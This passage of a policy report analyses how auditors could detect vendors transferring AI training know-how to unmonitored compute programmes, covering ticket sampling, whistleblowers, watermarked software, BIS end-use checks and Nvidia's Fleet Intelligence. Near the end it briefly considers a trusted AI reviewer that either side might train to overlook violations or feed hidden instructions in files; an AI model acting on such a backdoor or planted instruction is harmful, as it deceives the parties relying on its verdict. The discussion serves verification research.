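A vendor usually opens a ticket for each support request, noting who asked, what went wrong, who worked on it and how it ended. Session logs list the commands an engineer ran. Release records show which software the vendor sent to which machines, and staff lists name the people who are allowed to deal with the vendor.

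Auditors learn most by comparing these records. Suppose a site's licence allows repairs but not tuning, and a ticket reports a bad cable. The session log shows that the engineer spent two hours running a profiler, which isn't needed to replace a cable. Two days later the vendor sent the site a new communication library. The cable may well have been bad, but somebody also seems to have tuned the training run.

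A large site would produce too many tickets to examine this closely, so auditors would take a sample. In an invented example, 50 of a year's 5,000 tickets broke the rules, and the auditors pick 300 at random. Each bad ticket has a 6% chance of being picked, so the auditors have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.94⁵⁰) of picking at least one.

They also have to recognise it. If they spot only one breach in three, each bad ticket has a 2% chance of being both drawn and spotted, and the chance of finding any falls to about 64%. In general, auditors who draw n of N tickets, and recognise a fraction r of the breaches they read, find at least one of b breaches with a probability of about

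1 − (1 − r × n/N)ᵇ.

| Breaches in 5,000 tickets | Tickets sampled | Breaches recognised | Chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 300 | All | 95% |
| 50 | 300 | One in three | 64% |
| 50 | 870 | One in three | 95% |
| 5 | 300 | All | 27% |
| 5 | 300 | One in three | 10% |

Random sampling usually finds common breaches but is likely to miss rare ones. That is a problem here because a single session on job placement could help an unmonitored programme more than fifty careless remarks about cables.

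Auditors can do better by reading every ticket of the riskiest kind. If all five breaches in the last row were among 400 tickets about slow training runs, auditors who read all 400 would have an 87% chance of finding at least one, even if they recognised only one breach in three. That assumes they miss breaches at random, but auditors who don't realise that advice on job placement counts as tuning will miss it every time, just as many of Microsoft's digital escorts could not judge the commands they pasted.

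None of these percentages applies to unrecorded help. Auditors can look for gaps by comparing tickets with building entry logs, travel claims and remote connections, since a visit without a ticket needs explaining. But advice given over dinner may leave no record other than a restaurant bill. People who knowingly break a rule also have the most reason not to write it down, so a sample with no violations is weaker evidence against deliberate violations than against careless ones.

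### Following people and files

Staff are the best source on whether know-how has left a site. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) proposes protecting and paying whistleblowers. It cites the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties that result from their information. Three people who exposed the misuse of customers' money at the bank Merrill Lynch received $83 million, a fifth of the $415 million settlement.

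That scheme would be hard to adapt to indirect capability transfer, which often breaks no rule. An engineer who reports that a former colleague now tunes an unmonitored cluster may be describing a lawful job change, in which case there would be no penalty to share. A licence could fix this by requiring the customer to report such moves, which would make hiding one a breach. Whistleblowers also need somebody to act on what they report. Al Coates, the Air Force officer who monitored satellite launches in China, said the Pentagon never responded to him.

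A government might stop employees from contacting the authority. Wasil and colleagues suggest regular staff interviews as a possible remedy. If inspectors interview everyone on the staff list, an employee with something to report doesn't have to stand out by asking for a meeting.

The most useful interview questions would be about facts that inspectors can check elsewhere, such as which clusters a person has worked on since the last interview. Asking what someone learned from the vendor would be less useful, because engineers often can't remember where an idea came from. A government can also coach its staff beforehand, and inspectors may be unable to interview people who have left the company.

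Scher and Thiergart expect interviews and whistleblower programmes to work for a wide range of claims, including those about how developers train models and how factories make chips. This is reasonable for a secret data centre, because many people have to build and run it. But Wasil and colleagues list secrecy and keeping the organisation small as ways to evade whistleblowers, and indirect transfer may need only one person who remembers a setting.

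Files are easier to trace than ideas. A vendor can give each site a slightly different copy of the same software, for example by changing the order of its internal parts or adding an unused number. If one of these copies turns up at another company, the vendor can tell which site it came from. Film studios mark preview copies for the same reason.

A marked copy of the vendor's software can be traced to a site only if someone finds it. Inspectors can't search an unmonitored cluster, though its operators may expose the copy by sending the vendor a crash report that contains the mark. Customers who suspect marking can compare copies from two sites and remove the differences, or have an AI agent write replacement software. The mark also doesn't identify the person who took the copy or show whether anyone left with an understanding of the reasoning behind the software.

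### Explaining a rise in training efficiency

To measure what an unmonitored programme gained, auditors would first look at how efficiently it trains models. They would usually have to rely on figures the developer chose to publish, as DeepSeek did for V3, and outsiders may doubt those figures.

Suppose the auditors do get reliable figures showing that the programme does 40% more useful work per chip than a year ago. During that year its engineers also installed the vendor's public updates, read new papers, hired experienced people and used AI agents to write kernels. Nvidia's public updates in 2024 raised throughput by 57% on the same chips, so public software alone could explain the whole increase.

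Gains like these multiply. The auditors might estimate that public updates made the programme between 1.1 and 1.3 times as fast, and that everything else its engineers did lawfully and independently made it between 1 and 1.1 times as fast. They could then calculate the range left for leaked know-how:

- at least 1.4 ÷ (1.3 × 1.1), or about 0.98
- at most 1.4 ÷ (1.1 × 1), or about 1.27

The leak might have increased the programme's output by more than a quarter, or not increased it. The auditors could narrow the range by testing the public updates on similar chips, but they would need to know the programme's hardware, its models and its old settings.

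Auditors could also compare the programme with others that had no connection to the monitored site, but few programmes are this large, and they differ in their chips, models and staff. A jump in efficiency just after a vendor's visit would be evidence that the vendor had helped, unless the visit coincided with a new software release. Even if auditors could prove that a fix came from the vendor, they would not know how soon the programme would have found it alone. American officials had this difficulty with the Intelsat 708 review, even though they had the reviewers' report.

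A shared oddity would be better evidence of copying than a shared improvement. If the vendor's settings at the monitored site include a pointless value that nobody would choose independently, and auditors find the same value elsewhere, somebody probably copied it. Such a match could prove a leak, but it wouldn't show how much the leak helped. Comparing settings also wouldn't detect the transfer of a general skill, such as knowing to check the network before rewriting a kernel.

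### What American officials check now

The US government already audits some exported chips through *end-use checks*. BIS staff use export records, licences and intelligence to pick a shipment, then tell the foreign company or its government that an officer is coming. The officer visits to confirm that the goods are there and that the customer is using them as intended. Each check is rated favourable, unfavourable or, if the officer could not complete it, unverified.

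The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026) describes this process and examines checks related to Russia and Belarus. Of 676 checks in the 2022 and 2023 fiscal years, officials rated 544 favourable, 38 unfavourable and 94 unverified. These figures are a poor guide to how common violations are, because the bureau's staff chose shipments inconsistently. One looked at exports from the past 12 months, while another went back up to five years. Most staff the auditors interviewed did not know about or use the bureau's main guide to choosing targets.

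The number of checks is growing. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress* counts 1,840 in 73 countries in fiscal year 2025, only 54 of them before shipment. A House bill reproduced by congress.wiki puts the previous year's total at more than 1,400 in 60 countries.

Officers posted abroad carried out about 88% of the 2025 checks. The bill gives their number as 11, while Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025) gives it as 12. Twelve officers would each have had to complete about 135 checks in the year, or more than two a week. At that pace, an officer has time to count racks but not to reconstruct a year of a vendor's engineering help.

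Kessler (2026), the head of BIS, told Congress in July 2026 that the bureau had 25 enforcement officials overseas and would have 65 under the proposed budget. The whole enforcement unit would grow from 299 positions to 669. The budget would also pay for more engineers and technical experts to assess cases. These specialists would probably help an audit of vendor support more than extra visits would, because someone has to be able to distinguish repairs from tuning.

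Checks in China are rarer relative to the volume of trade. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) found that in fiscal year 2024, BIS selected 174 of about 1.79 million exports to China and Hong Kong for checks after shipment, or roughly one in 10,000. Most of those exports were presumably harmless, so the low rate is less worrying than it looks.

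The way BIS managed the checks is more worrying. Over five years it selected 642 exports for visits, but 23 of the visits never happened, and managers learned of this only from the auditors. In another 13 cases, staff did not put Chinese companies on a watch list after unsatisfactory results. BIS accepted the auditors' recommendations and said it was working on them.

Even if they were better managed, these checks would not cover know-how, because BIS selects them from export transactions. An engineer's advice about equipment the customer already owns normally involves no new shipment.

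### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence can check chips between visits. The program runs on each machine and sends data about its chips to an online service that Nvidia manages. It began as an optional product, and Jacobs pointed out in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that it was unlikely to stop smugglers because operators could decline to install it. Nvidia also can't use it to switch off a chip.

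On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require the tool at "neoclouds", cloud companies that specialise in AI computing, outside the United States. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the tool already covered more than 100,000 GPUs. Mint's *Nvidia announces expanded national security, export control compliance programs* quotes the company as saying that customers would use it to verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits. Nvidia also promised to continue inspecting customers' sites after delivery. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that Nvidia did not say how it would enforce the requirement or penalise companies that ignored it.

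According to Nvidia's technical introduction, the tool checks a chip's identity by remote attestation, in which Nvidia's servers verify a signed record of the chip's firmware and configuration. The check runs daily or on demand.

The program's tamper check works on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations but not on Hopper, which includes the H200s that US officials license for China. The program can list Hopper chips but can't prove that nobody has tampered with them. The introduction describes grouping machines by location but doesn't explain how the tool would detect a false location.

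Auditors can't tell from a chip's identity and location what the people around it have learned. But Fleet Intelligence also records how busy the chips are and how well their connections perform, which could help auditors check support tickets. If a ticket mentions only one bad cable, and activity then rises across every machine at the site, auditors should ask what else the engineer did. This check could miss good tuning, because a chip that is waiting for others may already count as busy, so the activity figure might barely change.

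The tool is also a form of vendor support. It identifies underused machines, analyses faults and recommends repairs, and Nvidia offers it free to owners of its data-centre chips. An unmonitored programme could use it to find idle machines if its operators were willing to send the data to Nvidia. The help is basic compared with a visit from an engineer, but governments that require the tool for monitoring will also spread this support.

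### What proposals for AI agreements would add

Proposals for international AI agreements include more intrusive checks than BIS makes. Wasil and colleagues describe inspections of AI developers as well as data centres. Inspectors would interview staff, audit documents and records of training runs, and perhaps review code. With that access they could compare the code before and after a vendor's visit, which would catch some tuning that never appeared in a ticket.

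Tuning can also make the compute accounting that Scher and Thiergart propose less reliable. Suppose a vendor's engineer makes a declared training run 25% faster, so that it needs 800,000 chip-hours instead of 1 million. The site could keep reporting 1 million and use the other 200,000 for something else. Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors rerun part of a declared job in a data centre both sides trust, but this would expose the false report only if the site handed over the faster version of its code. An auditor who saw from the support tickets that the vendor had tuned the run would know to ask for the faster code.

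Developers will resist showing code to foreign inspectors. Scher and Thiergart suggest that an AI system trusted by both sides could examine secret material and report only an agreed conclusion. For a support audit, the system might read the tickets, session logs and code inside a sealed environment, then report whether the vendor's help had gone beyond the licence. Unlike a human reviewer, it could read all 5,000 tickets, and its operators could erase its memory afterwards.

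Such a reviewer could also compare code from a monitored site with code from an unmonitored one, looking for the kind of shared oddity described earlier. But the unmonitored programme would have to give the reviewer access to its code, and a government that agreed to this would have accepted some monitoring of that programme.

Both sides would also have to trust the reviewer. Either might fear that the other had trained it to overlook certain things or hidden instructions for it in the files. Scher and Thiergart say this approach depends on favourable progress in AI, and warn that the protected hardware in existing chips may not withstand a determined government.

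They also discuss AI systems that refuse to help anyone violate an agreement. They think developers could probably achieve this for current systems with a few years of work, but that it may be extremely hard for more capable ones. A vendor could use such a system to answer support requests. Every exchange would then pass through a computer, so much less help would go unrecorded, but the customer's staff would still learn from the answers.

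### Technical help as a reward for joining

A government may want something in return for accepting inspectors, and technical help is an obvious thing to offer. Scher and Thiergart deliberately leave benefit-sharing out of their study. Wasil and colleagues aim their ten methods at unauthorised training runs and data centres. Neither group set out to check how a country uses technical help it received for joining.

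A country that joined partly to gain expertise from suppliers would expect its engineers to use it widely, as the UAE does, so an auditor who found them doing so might not have found a breach. The agreement would first have to define which uses it allowed. It could also require the country to declare whom the suppliers had trained and where those people worked, much as the Additional Protocol requires states to declare nuclear research that involves no nuclear material.

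The suppliers could then provide the help in stages, each conditional on a satisfactory staff list from the previous year. A supplier that still had something to teach would have more influence than Canada had after Rajasthan, but only until the customer's engineers, or their AI agents, no longer needed its help.
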